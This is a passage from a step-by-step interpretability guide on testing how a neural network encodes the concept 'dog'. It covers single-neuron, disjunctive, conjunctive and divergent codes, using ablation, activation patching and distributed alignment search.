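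2. **Measure precision and recall.** One neuron that scores high on both suggests a single-neuron code, and several suggest duplicates. Several precise neurons that each cover some of the dogs suggest a disjunctive code that divides the cases. High recall with low precision suggests a divergent or conjunctive code. If a randomly initialised copy gives equally good matches, they aren't evidence of a learned code.

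3. **Find the readers.** Look for downstream units that respond to dogs and whose response depends on these neurons. If there are none, the concept may be decodable from the neurons, but there is no evidence that the network uses them to encode it.

4. **Remove neurons one at a time, then together.** Replace their activations with typical values from similar images without dogs, and measure each reader before later layers can compensate. If removing one neuron abolishes the response to all dogs, the code is single-neuron or conjunctive, or the neuron is part of a divergent code. If only some dogs are affected, the neurons probably divide the cases. If removing one neuron does little but removing several abolishes the response, they are probably duplicates. If one reader loses the concept and another keeps it, the readers use different neurons, which favours a divergent code.

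5. **Restore neurons one at a time.** Copy their activations from an image with a dog into a similar image without one. If only one neuron can restore the reader's response, that favours a single-neuron code. If any of several can, that favours a disjunctive code. If they work only in combination, the reader is conjunctive, though the neurons may still be shared.

6. **Test the other concepts.** Check whether the same neurons are necessary for wolves, cats or anything else that activates them. If they are, and different readers combine them with different neurons or weights, that is strong evidence for a divergent code. If no other concept suffers, the neurons are probably dedicated to dogs.

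7. **Search for a direction if no small group works.** Distributed alignment search may find one. Check that the neurons contributing most to it both vary with the concept and affect the readers. If the effect comes from small contributions by most of the layer, the concept is probably spread across it.

8. **Repeat the tests for the narrower concept.** If "left-facing dog" has a single-neuron code and "dog" has a disjunctive one, the results are consistent, and researchers should report both.
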